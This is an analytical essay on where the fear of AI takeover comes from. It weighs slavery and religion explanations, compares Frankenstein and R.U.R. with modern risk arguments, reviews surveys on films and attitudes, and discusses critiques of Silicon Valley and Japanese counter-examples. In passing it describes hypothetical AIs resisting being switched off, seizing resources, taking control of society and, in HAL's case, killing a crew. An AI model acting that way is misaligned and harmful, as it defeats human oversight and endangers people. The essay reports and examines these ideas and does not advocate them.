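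Čapek's robots begin as workers, and Joi Ito suggests that the fear of robots is fundamentally a fear of slaves. His 2018 essay, which the MIT Media Lab hosts as *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, combines an argument about Shinto with one about slavery. He argues that farmers came to regard land and animals as property, and later other people too, and that those in power have feared being overthrown by the oppressed ever since mass slavery began. He wonders whether this fear is "almost uniquely Judeo-Christian" and whether it contributes to the Western fear of robots. He adds that Japan had something that could be called slavery, but "never at an industrial scale".

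Ito's main historical example comes from Ibram X. Kendi's *Stamped from the Beginning*, a history of racist ideas in America. Colonial planters argued over whether to let slaves become Christians. Some feared they would have to free converts, and others thought Christianity would make slaves more docile. Ito sees this as a debate about control, and he compares it with rich men now paying for research on controlling the machines they are racing to build.

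Other writers reach similar conclusions through philosophy. *Robot Dialectics*, in Oxford Political Review, starts from Hegel's account of master and slave, in which each comes to know himself through the struggle with the other. On this reading, oppressed robots revive the old fear of slave revolt. According to e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon thought people feared robots because they only knew how to treat machines as mechanized slaves.

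A speech in the British Parliament is better evidence than any of these for a link between the two fears. In March 1824, months after a slave revolt in the colony of Demerara, the foreign secretary George Canning warned the House of Commons against freeing slaves at once. He said this would be like raising up the creature in "the splendid fiction of a recent romance", with the strength of a man and the mind of a child. His listeners would have recognized *Frankenstein*, published six years earlier. Canning was using Shelley's creature to stand for rebellious slaves.

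The evidence gives much less support to the suggestion that only Jews and Christians had this fear. The Roman philosopher Seneca, a pagan, recorded that the Senate once considered making slaves wear distinctive dress. The senators dropped the idea when they saw the danger of letting slaves count their masters.

In 869, enslaved East Africans rebelled in the marshes of southern Iraq, where their owners worked them in large gangs to strip the salt crust from the soil. Arabic writers called them the Zanj. Their leader, Ali ibn Muhammad, was a free man who promised them wealth and slaves of their own. They sacked Basra in 871, built a capital and held out against the caliph's armies until 883. Historians disagree about how many of the rebels were slaves, because peasants and Bedouin joined them. But the uprising was a large revolt against something close to plantation slavery in a Muslim empire,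 and the historian al-Tabari, who lived through it, wrote about its leader with loathing.

Muslim rulers also bought boys from the Eurasian steppe and trained them as cavalry. They had no local family and owed everything to their master, which was supposed to make them loyal. Nizam al-Mulk, chief minister to the Seljuk sultans in the eleventh century, quoted a verse in which one obedient slave is better than three hundred sons, because sons want their father dead. But he advised rulers to recruit troops from several peoples, so that no single group could conspire. He had reason to worry, because Turkish slave guards had murdered a caliph in 861.

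In Egypt, slave soldiers called Mamluks took the throne. In 1250 a new sultan, Turanshah, began to favour his own followers over his late father's Mamluks. Chroniclers say that when he was drunk he slashed the tops off candles with his sword and named the officers he would treat the same way. The Mamluks killed him, and Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until 1517.

Widening Ito's phrase to include Islam, which shares much with Judaism and Christianity, would still leave out Korea, where Buddhists and Confucians owned very large numbers of slaves. In 1198 a slave named Manjeok plotted to have the slaves of the capital kill their masters and burn the registers that recorded their status, but an informer revealed the plan.

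A more defensible version of the hypothesis would leave out religion and attribute the fear of robots to a history of mass slavery, wherever it occurred. If that were right, Koreans, Iraqis and Egyptians would worry about robots about as much as Americans do, and Finns, who had no comparable slavery, would worry less. A story in Ito's essay doesn't fit either version. Ito repeats the writer Douglas Rushkoff's account of wealthy financiers who were planning for the collapse of society and wondered how they would control their armed guards. One of their ideas was to replace the guards with robots, because they feared being overthrown by people and thought robots would be safer.

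### Resentment and indifference

The creature in *Frankenstein*, Čapek's robots and the Zanj all had a grievance, but the AI in the usual modern argument does not. Billy Stratton, who teaches literature at the University of Denver, points out that Stephen Hawking's warnings did not assume AI would have evil intent. Hawking thought a superintelligent AI would be very good at achieving its goals, and "if those goals aren't aligned with ours, we're in trouble". The machine Minsky imagined also turned people into computing hardware without any hostility toward them.

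| | *Frankenstein* | *R.U.R.* | The modern risk argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Revenge | Resentment of human masters and a wish to rule | Indifference: people are in the way, or are useful material |
| Cause | His maker abandons him and strangers attack him | Exploitation, and a scientist who makes some robots more human | A badly specified goal, or training that instils the wrong one |
| Capability | One being, stronger and hardier than a man | A vast workforce that governments have armed | Better than people at planning, persuasion and invention, and able to copy itself |
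| Scale | One family and its friends | All of humanity but one man | Possibly all of humanity |

The different motives call for different remedies. Victor could probably have prevented the murders by looking after his creature, and the factory could have stopped exploiting its robots or left them without feelings. None of this would help with Minsky's machine, which needs a better goal or an off switch it cannot evade. Someone whose worry about AI came entirely from *Frankenstein* would ask whether we are being kind to the machines. Some people, including Ito, do ask that, but it is a different question from whether we can control the machines.

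The stories could well have caused some of people's fears. They supply the image of armed humanoid robots, the expectation that a conscious machine would want its freedom, and the feeling that a scientist who makes life has overstepped. *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator* may also have made the extermination of humanity easier to imagine, which could lead people to accept weak arguments that it is likely.

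These stories do not account for the fear of people misusing an obedient AI, and it is hard to see how they could have produced the fear that governments will hand one decision after another to systems that nobody understands. An essay in e-flux criticizes popular fiction for failing to teach people to fear imperfect automated systems with full control over society, which it considers the likelier outcome. Stories of resentful creatures also do not lead naturally to the idea of a machine that destroys people without caring about them.

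Stories about wishes do lead there. In them, magic gives people exactly what they asked for and not what they wanted. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, used W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902) to explain the danger of automation. An essay on AI ethics from the publisher Urbanomic recounts his example. A family wishes for money and receives it because their son has died. They wish him back, are terrified by what returns, and use their last wish to send it away. Wiener thought a machine told to play for victory would pursue it with just as little regard for anything else.

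This tale is a better candidate than *Frankenstein* for the literary origin of AI risk, but Wiener had other evidence. When he published a warning of this kind in *Science* in 1960, he could discuss a real draughts program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it. He used the tale to explain a point he could have made without it.

The mathematician I. J. Good was more open about his debt to fiction. In a 1965 paper on "ultraintelligent" machines, he remarked that outside science fiction, people seldom asked how to keep such a machine under control, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), so the influence ran in both directions. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel version, the computer HAL kills most of the crew after its orders to keep a secret from them conflict with its duty to be truthful,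 so it belongs on the right-hand side of the table more than on the left.

### Whether the films frighten people

The claim that fiction causes the fear can be tested, at least among the general public. One difficulty is that the fiction is mixed. Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) responds to a claim that American films turn people against autonomous weapons by pointing out that the same films and series are full of benign killer robots. *Terminator 2* (1991), for instance, has a Terminator as its hero.

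People who have seen more robot films tend to have less negative attitudes towards robots. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, surveyed 287 people, 132 of them at a London screening of *Blade Runner* and the rest online. They asked which of twelve films each person had seen and measured negative attitudes towards robots with an 11-item scale. The correlation between the number of films seen and negative attitudes was modest, at −.281. *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, which have sympathetic robots, were each associated with slightly warmer attitudes. None of the films with menacing robots, including *The Terminator*, was associated with colder ones. Riek and colleagues acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction probably like technology to begin with, so the films may have had no effect in either direction.

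A Penn State survey of 379 people aged 60 to 86 had a similar result. The researchers asked them to name up to three films with robots, and those who felt more sympathy for the robots they remembered were less anxious about robots in general.

General attitudes are a poor guide to fears of a takeover, however. Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations?*, measured the two separately in an online survey of 433 mostly young and well-educated Europeans. They showed participants 25 fictional robots and counted how many each person knew. They measured general anxiety with part of the existing Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, and wrote twelve new items about fear of a takeover, such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans."

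People who knew more of the menacing robots, such as HAL and the Terminator, were more likely to expect a takeover (a standardized coefficient of 0.28, where 0 means no relation). Knowing these robots did not predict general anxiety. Among these studies, this is the best support for the origin claim, but it is limited. All the predictors together, including contact with real robots, explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's fear of a takeover. Horstmann and Krämer also took the survey items from common science fiction plots, so people who knew the plots may have found the items more familiar. And a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the films caused the fear or fearful people remember those films better.

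Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young came closer to testing cause and effect. In Good Authority, the two political scientists describe an experiment in which they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans whether to ban autonomous weapons. Half of the participants were asked about the weapons only after answering questions about the science fiction they had seen. The other half answered in the reverse order. Carpenter and Young also tested whether using the phrase "killer robots" in the questions mattered. Neither the order nor the phrase had a significant effect overall. The heaviest viewers of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially when the film questions came first. Few participants mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words. But reminding people of films they saw years ago is a weak treatment, and the experiment measured opposition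 to weapons, not fear of extinction.

Non-fiction had clearer effects. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read short texts. The 97 who read published articles about catastrophic risks from AI had a worse opinion of its effect on society afterwards, and less faith in safety testing. The result on whether humans might lose control was inconclusive, perhaps because the questions before and after reading were different. The other 718 read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described systems as thinking and deciding. The use of such language made little or no difference. That counts against the idea, common among critics, that people fear AI because others describe it in human terms, although Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure might have an effect that one session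 did not.

In three experiments with 10,800 participants in all, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that reading headlines about AI catastrophe was enough to raise concern about catastrophic risk (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Participants still worried much more about immediate harms, and the headlines did not reduce that worry. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the study's figures to argue that worrying about one AI risk doesn't usually displace worry about others.

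A long argument may have more effect, at least on a willing audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and debate at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 per cent lowered it. The audience had chosen to come and was already far more worried than the public, so the figures are weak evidence of how anyone else would respond.

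A defender of the origin claim could reply that arguments and headlines only affect these readers because they have been watching films like *The Terminator* since childhood. None of these studies rules this out. Researchers could test it by giving the same articles to people who have seen many such films and people who have seen almost none, or by showing a machine-revolt film to a random half of a group and asking everyone about extinction some weeks later.

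## The argument from Silicon Valley

Other critics attribute the fear to the habits, beliefs or business interests of the people who build and fund AI, rather than to scripture or fiction. By "the West" they mean Silicon Valley, but they agree on little else.

### A devil in their own image

In 2017 Elon Musk described to Vanity Fair a self-improving strawberry-picking AI that might decide the way to get the most strawberries is to destroy civilization and cover the earth with strawberry fields. The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) that technologists found this strange story plausible because they were used to organizations that behave like this. A technology start-up tries to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people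 with bad credit to take out car loans and took the payments straight from their earnings. Chiang also linked the assumption that nobody could switch the AI off to founders' habit of asking who is going to stop them.

Chiang concluded that technologists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He thought their fear was sincere but mistaken. If the warnings were a trick to distract the public from what the big companies were doing, he reasoned, Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing the loudest ones, but Zuckerberg was fairly relaxed about AI. Chiang worried far more about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about an AI catastrophe.

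In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected that anyone can find resemblances of this kind. He joked that physicists believe in black holes because superstar physicists like Einstein suck up resources that should go to the humanities. His more serious objection drew on his own practice. A patient says that her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist decides that she is projecting her own feelings, and the husband turns out to be abusing the children. Alexander belongs to the community around LessWrong, so he is a party to the dispute, but that doesn't weaken the objection.

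Chiang gave one reason that concerned the machines themselves. He thought the idea of superintelligence was so vague that it could just as well be a kindly genie, or a mathematician working only on theorems too abstract for people to follow. The mathematician is a poor example of a harmless superintelligence, since Marvin Minsky's machine turns the solar system into computing hardware in order to prove a theorem. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang argued in a later New Yorker article that programs are unlikely to design better and better versions of themselves without end. This objection is much more useful, and its merit doesn't depend on whether technology founders are modest.

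### Seven movements in one acronym

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres blame a family of ideas more than business habits. They call it TESCREAL, after the initials of seven movements, which Torres explains in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The first two are transhumanism and Extropianism, the name under which transhumanists first organized in the late 1980s. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to transform the world, and cosmists look forward to people merging with their technology and spreading through space. Rationalism grew out of LessWrong, effective altruists try to calculate how to do the most good, and longtermists think the far future should be our top priority because most of the people who will ever live may live then.

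Gebru and Torres published their case in the journal First Monday in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, summarizes their argument that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. AGI usually means a machine that can match people at any intellectual task. Torres points out that Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also notes that Nick Bostrom's list of existential risks included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until humanity became "less brainy".

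That passage is good evidence that eugenic ideas affected the early literature on existential risk, but it is not evidence about AI, because a forecast that a machine will kill everyone does not depend on any view about heredity. Fear of AI is linked more directly to longtermism. Torres argues that for longtermists the deaths of eight billion people would be a smaller loss than the trillions of future people who would never be born. This helps explain why some longtermists rank AI above poverty and climate change. But someone who cares only about people alive today would also want to prevent those eight billion deaths.

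The bundle also explains less about fear than it seems to, because it includes people who aren't afraid. Torres includes both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AGI built under present conditions to kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks the danger is slight. Shared beliefs may well explain why both men are convinced that AGI would be an enormous event, but they can't explain why the two disagree about whether people would survive it.

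Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* responds to Torres's description of these movements as a substitute religion by saying that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing especially sinister in that. Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the movements' history. In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they say that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but that nobody can properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. Yudkowsky would probably agree with them on this point.

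### Cults, bootleggers and salesmen

Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) placed people who worry about AI in a Western tradition of millenarianism, the expectation of a sudden and total transformation of the world. He said they had formed a cult and that everyone in the Bay Area knew it. He also compared them to supporters of Prohibition, which Baptists wanted on principle and bootleggers wanted because it made them rich. In his comparison, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI risk and the bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that keep out competitors. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him as saying that the problem with the bootleggers "is that they win."

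Andreessen argues that AI is a tool that people own and control, and that it will not spring to life like the robots in the movies. People do own today's AI and mostly control it, but the dispute is about whether they could control much more capable systems, and Andreessen assumes that they could. He also calls developing AI a moral obligation to our children and our future, a claim that is itself fairly millenarian.

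Many other critics now treat the fear as advertising. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender calls the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. The computer scientist Cal Newport has named the practice "doom trolling." In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing an animated graphic of its own trucks catching fire, then explaining that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He compares this with a June 2026 report on self-improving AI from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

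Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead fend off regulation by flooding the debate with possible future dangers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks the companies want regulation. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, quotes him accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that had set off a frenzy of state regulation.

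Critics on the left say that AI companies spread fear to avoid regulation, while critics on the right say they do it to obtain regulation. Both could be partly correct, because a large company might welcome rules about hypothetical future systems and resist rules about the products it sells today. But neither side has shown that the fear started as publicity. Chinese media also accuse American companies of spreading fear for commercial reasons, but that motive is easy to allege against anyone with something to sell.

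There is some evidence that the warnings are sincere. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes staff at the leading laboratories who spend their nights and weekends discussing with like-minded colleagues whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind, which they would be unlikely to do if the warnings were only advertising. Sincere warnings can still serve as marketing, and outsiders have good reason to ask why people who believe AI could destroy humankind are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed it up. Bender's complaint that the warnings distract from immediate harms has weaker support. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe did not make readers less concerned about those harms, although legislators have less time than survey participants and might respond differently.

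### Before there was a Silicon Valley

The fear that machines will overtake humans is much older than Silicon Valley, which suggests it did not start there. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who had read *On the Origin of Species*. Butler argued that machines had developed far faster than animals had evolved, and that people were steadily giving them more power to regulate themselves. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", he wrote. He expected machines to treat us kindly, much as we treat horses and dogs, but he still called for a war to the death against them.

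It is hard to tell how serious Butler was. Two years later he published another letter in the same newspaper, arguing that machines are extra human limbs, which is close to what Krikke says people in Asia think. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he gave the first letter's argument to a philosopher whose country had destroyed its machines. Butler was a clergyman's son who had refused to become a clergyman, and in 1863 he relied on the authority of Darwin, not the Bible.

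Living in the colony may also have influenced Butler. Darwin had cited New Zealand as a place where European species were rapidly displacing native ones, and a month after Butler's letter British troops invaded the Waikato, a Māori stronghold on the North Island. Butler did not mention the Māori, but he was a settler, and when he wrote that humans would become "the inferior race" he had an example of such a process around him. This gives some support to Syed Mustafa Ali's view that the fear belongs to people who hold power over others and can imagine losing it.

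Alan Turing, who had helped to design one of the first computers, took up Butler's idea in a lecture in Manchester in 1951. He argued that a machine could learn from experience as a child does. Once machines could think, he expected them to overtake us quickly, because they would not die and could become cleverer by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, and he referred his audience to *Erewhon*. On BBC radio that May he considered whether people could keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that even then we would feel humbled as a species. He compared the danger to being overtaken by pigs or rats, which nobody worries about because they have not been getting cleverer.

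Norbert Wiener gave a different reason in 1960. A machine that learns may find strategies its programmers did not foresee, and it may act too fast for them to step in. People therefore need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Besides "The Monkey's Paw", he drew on Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, and ten years earlier he had compared a learning machine to the genie in the *Arabian Nights*. He also wrote that a slave owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Although Joi Ito could have quoted this in support of his theory that the fear of robots is a fear of slaves, Wiener was using slavery as an example of a general difficulty, which he did not think went away when nobody was oppressed.

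Chiang's theory fits Wiener badly, because Wiener's view of the machines did not reflect a business ethos of his own. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he called for "a society based on human values other than buying or selling", and in 1949 he wrote to the head of the American car workers' union to warn him that automation would put his members out of work.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, made the argument about self-improvement in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could design one better than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was hopeful,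 and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depended on building the machine soon. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In autobiographical notes that James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anybody from stopping. He added that man would probably construct the machine "in his own image", a phrase Chiang used almost twenty years later.

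The argument reached Silicon Valley only with Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist in Palo Alto. In 2008 he used the economic theory of rational choice to argue that machines with many different goals would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, developed the point in 2012 and quoted Good in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book does open with a story about sparrows who decide to raise an owl, but Bostrom made it up.

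Alexander used some of this history against Chiang, arguing that the theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time, and that Silicon Valley took it up later. He was right about where they lived, but Torres has a partial answer. Both men had been active on the mailing list of the Extropians, whose movement began in California. As Torres says, Yudkowsky's hope also came before his fear. He founded his research institute, in Atlanta in 2000, to bring superintelligence about sooner, and began to worry about it afterwards. But Turing and Wiener were worried before any such movement existed.

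The idea therefore did not originate in Silicon Valley. The broader claim that it developed in the English-speaking world is better supported, since Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good all wrote in English. Turing had read Butler, Good had worked with Turing, and Bostrom had read Good, so agreement among these four is weaker evidence than if they had reached the idea independently. But the reasons changed at each step, from natural selection to machine learning to self-improvement to economics, and someone who had merely inherited a myth would not have needed new reasons.

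### What the Bay Area did do

The Californian explanation accounts much better for how a scattered worry became a public cause. The money came from a small number of people. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. According to Truthdig, he also co-founded two of the main organizations that warn about AI, the Future of Life Institute in the United States and a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who later joined Musk and Sam Altman in starting OpenAI. The same network has financed both AI development and the warnings about it, which probably explains much of the suspicion.

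Its members also supplied the vocabulary. Torres credits a former Extropian, Ben Goertzel, with naming AGI, and "existential risk" is Bostrom's term. This language has since reached European politics. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco gathered signatures for a statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament that September.

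Bareis and colleagues wanted to know what academics assume when they write about such risks. In September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for work in English that combined AI with terms such as "human extinction". They found 233 items and kept 81 after removing duplicates and off-topic articles. At least two of the three reviewers read each one. Bold claims with little support were common. Many authors described AI in human terms, and a considerable number connected loss of control with consciousness or self-awareness, neither of which Omohundro's argument requires. Few discussed the power of large companies or the physical infrastructure that AI needs.

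This is useful evidence that much of the academic literature is weaker than its best arguments, and that dramatic scenarios crowd out duller ones. It is less useful as evidence about Silicon Valley, because the reviewers left out the books and blog posts that they acknowledge dominate the debate. They also credit Andreessen's political connections with moving the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy, which is odd because he calls the people behind that agenda a cult.

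Other studies rely on smaller selections. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one manifesto each from Yudkowsky's institute, Andreessen and DAIR. They argue that all three camps treat the course of AI as more or less fixed, which leaves little room for ordinary regulation, though they also read DAIR as inviting people to refuse harmful systems. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, studied statements and documents by leaders in the field. He argues that venture capital thrives on promises set too far in the future for anyone to check, and that talk of humanity's survival lets investors present a gamble as a duty. Both studies are interpretations of texts the researchers chose, so they show how the rhetoric works but not how common it is.

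In *Culture in the Code*, an essay without survey data, the anthropologist Schmer-Galunder (2026) suggests that people who expect an AI catastrophe and people who want to speed AI up both assume AGI is inevitable. She thinks mid-twentieth-century science fiction in English probably did most to shape their outlook, though she also mentions Pandora, the Greek bronze giant Talos and Čapek's robots. If she is right that both groups share this assumption, Bay Area culture may have influenced the proposed remedies more than the fear itself, because people who are sure that somebody will build AGI tend to conclude that they had better build it first.

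### Companies as slow machines

Chiang's comparison between AI and corporations can also support the people he was criticizing. He wrote that we already live among "machines that demonstrate a complete lack of insight", meaning companies. The people in them can usually see when they are doing harm, but the market does not reward them for acting on it. A company pursues profit or market share as a measurable proxy for the good it is supposed to do. Chiang found it ironic that anyone hoped to give AI a sense of ethics when society had failed to give one to Facebook and Amazon.

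That is nearly Wiener's warning about purposes, with a real example. Alexander used nuclear fusion to make the point. Stars resemble fusion power plants because the same process drives both, and nobody would conclude from this that fusion power is impossible. One of his readers added that Chiang's comparison could show AI to be harmless only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang believes the opposite. Another mentioned the British novelist Charles Stross, who calls corporations "slow AI" and uses their history to guess what faster AI will do.

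The likeness between companies and AI systems is imperfect. Companies consist of people who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order, and they need courts and banks to operate. An AI system that copied itself from one computer to another would have fewer of these restraints. But corporations have existed for centuries, and governments have broken some up and taxed and regulated the rest without first solving the problem of corporate ethics. This suggests that outside control can work on an agent with bad goals, at least if the agent is slow enough for a legislature to keep up with.

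Proxy goals also go wrong outside capitalism. Soviet planners judged their whaling fleets largely by the weight of their catch. Between the late 1940s and the 1970s, the fleets killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported. The country had little demand for the meat, and the crews threw much of it back into the sea. Soviet biologists warned their superiors that the whale populations were collapsing, but the ships went out again the next season to meet the plan.

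## Japan as the counter-example: stories and surveys

People who claim that some cultures do not fear AI usually mean Japan. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) reports that by 2000 the country had ten times as many industrial robots per head as the United States. Its most famous comic-book hero is a robot boy. If the Japanese had never imagined machines turning on people, the absence claim would be true of at least one large, technically advanced country. If their religion were the reason, the origin claim would also gain support.

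### The case for a difference

In an MIT Media Lab essay, Joi Ito attributes the difference to religion as well as slavery. He heard the religious explanation in the late 1980s, at a Honda Foundation meeting, from a Japanese professor whose name he has forgotten. Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, is animist. It holds that spirits live in rocks, tools, homes and even empty spaces, and that humans do not stand above the rest of nature. The professor argued that Westerners think it childish or even bad to treat a thing as though it had a spirit. He contrasted the Luddites, who smashed mechanical looms in nineteenth-century England, with Japanese factory workers who gave a robot a cap and a name and treated it as a colleague.

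The contrast with the Luddites is weaker than it looks, because the Luddites were losing their livelihoods. Japanese companies that brought in robots usually retrained the workers for other jobs, as MacDorman and colleagues point out, whereas American companies more often dismissed them. Workers with a job for life had less reason to resent the robots, whatever they believed about spirits.

Ito also quotes Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created Astro Boy. In the comic, which began in the early 1950s, a scientist builds a robot to replace his dead son and then rejects it. A kinder professor takes the robot in and guides it as it fights crime. Tezuka said that the Japanese see people, insects and rocks as all one and do not share the Western distrust of robots as false humans, "so here you find no resistance, simply quiet acceptance."

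Naho Kitano, in *'Rinri'* (2006), tried to explain how belief in spirits could make people welcome robots. The Japanese first found spirits in the sun, mountains and trees, she writes, and later in manufactured things. In earlier centuries people often marked a tool with its owner's name and the date of its first use, the day it acquired its own spirit. Some still take broken tools to a temple or shrine for a ritual burning, or drive their cars to a shrine at New Year to pray for safety. In December 2005 the robot company Tmsuk took its humanoid Kiyomori to the Munakata Taisha shrine and prayed for safe robots and a successful robot industry.

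Kitano combines this with *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, which she takes to mean keeping harmony among people who each know their place in a group. A robot that serves one household for years can also acquire a place, and its spirit becomes linked to its owner's. She thinks that if the owner treats it properly, people will expect it to behave well in return. But the robot has this identity, she adds, only while the owner is using it. Her theory explains why people might trust a machine that belongs to somebody, but she does not discuss what happens once a machine stops obeying its owner.

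Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, turned the tradition into a proposal about AI safety in *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025). It calls for humans and AIs to live together and protect each other's well-being, citing a Japanese custom of welcoming robots and other non-human beings as companions. In *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, Yamakawa rejects a master-servant relationship and wants people to accept AI as a partner. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Hitoshi Matsubara, a veteran AI researcher, said he agreed to sign "almost reflexively" and attributed this to the *Astro Boy* he had known as a child. A column on NDTV contrasted Yamakawa's view with "the Terminator school" of thinking about AI.

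Yet Yamakawa wrote the manifesto because he was worried. It opens with "the growing risk of uncontrollable advanced AI systems", and he considers the chance of catastrophe for human society more than negligible. He thinks the control methods Western researchers favour may fail as systems become more general and independent, so he looks for another way to survive. An early signatory was Roman Yampolskiy, an American computer scientist who doubts that anyone could control a superintelligent machine. When the manifesto appeared on an English-language forum, a reader objected that nobody could live as an equal with a superintelligence without first solving the control problem. Another replied that Yamakawa wanted people to prepare for the case in which control fails. Japanese tradition may well have influenced Yamakawa's remedy, but he agrees with many Californians about the danger.

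### Tools that take revenge

Kitano writes that the spirits of everyday tools live in harmony with people, but medieval storytellers did not always describe them that way. *Tsukumogami ki* ("Record of Tool Spirits"), an illustrated tale from the Muromachi period (1336–1573), opens with the warning that a tool acquires a spirit after a hundred years and begins to play tricks on people, which is why households throw out their old things in the big cleaning before New Year.

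In one story, discarded tools in Kyoto meet one winter and complain that their owners dumped them in the street after years of faithful service. A string of prayer beads urges them to forgive, and they beat it and drive it away. They then turn into demons, settle in the hills outside the city, and come down to carry off people and cattle for food. Buddhist prayers defeat them, and they repent, become monks and reach enlightenment. Whoever wrote the tale wanted to show that the Shingon school of Buddhism could save even tools.

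*Konjaku monogatari shū*, an older collection from the early twelfth century, includes a grimmer story. A nobleman in Kyoto sees a little oil jar hopping along the street. It jumps at the door of a house until it gets in through the keyhole, and he later learns that a young woman inside has died.

The Kyoto tools, like the robots in *R.U.R.*, were made for work, resent their treatment and kill people. The tale is probably older than the arrival of the first Christian missionaries in Japan in 1549, so neither the Bible nor Shelley can have supplied the plot. Unlike the robots, the demons eat only some of the people of Kyoto and never think of wiping out humanity. The tale is good evidence against the idea that only Jews and Christians could imagine their creations turning on them, but it is not evidence that medieval Japanese people foresaw extinction.

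It also fits Kitano's theory, perhaps more closely than she would like, because the tools behave well while they have owners and become dangerous when the owners break the bond.

The philosopher Makoto Kureha (呉羽, 2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), distinguishes attributing a soul to an object from being friendly towards it, two attitudes that writers on this subject tend to conflate. A man who hits his television because the picture is bad is treating it as a living thing, but not in a friendly way. In one study, children who "abused" a robot in public generally thought of it as something like a person, but did it anyway out of curiosity, for fun or because someone told them to. Kureha also points to the tool spirits, which could put curses on people.

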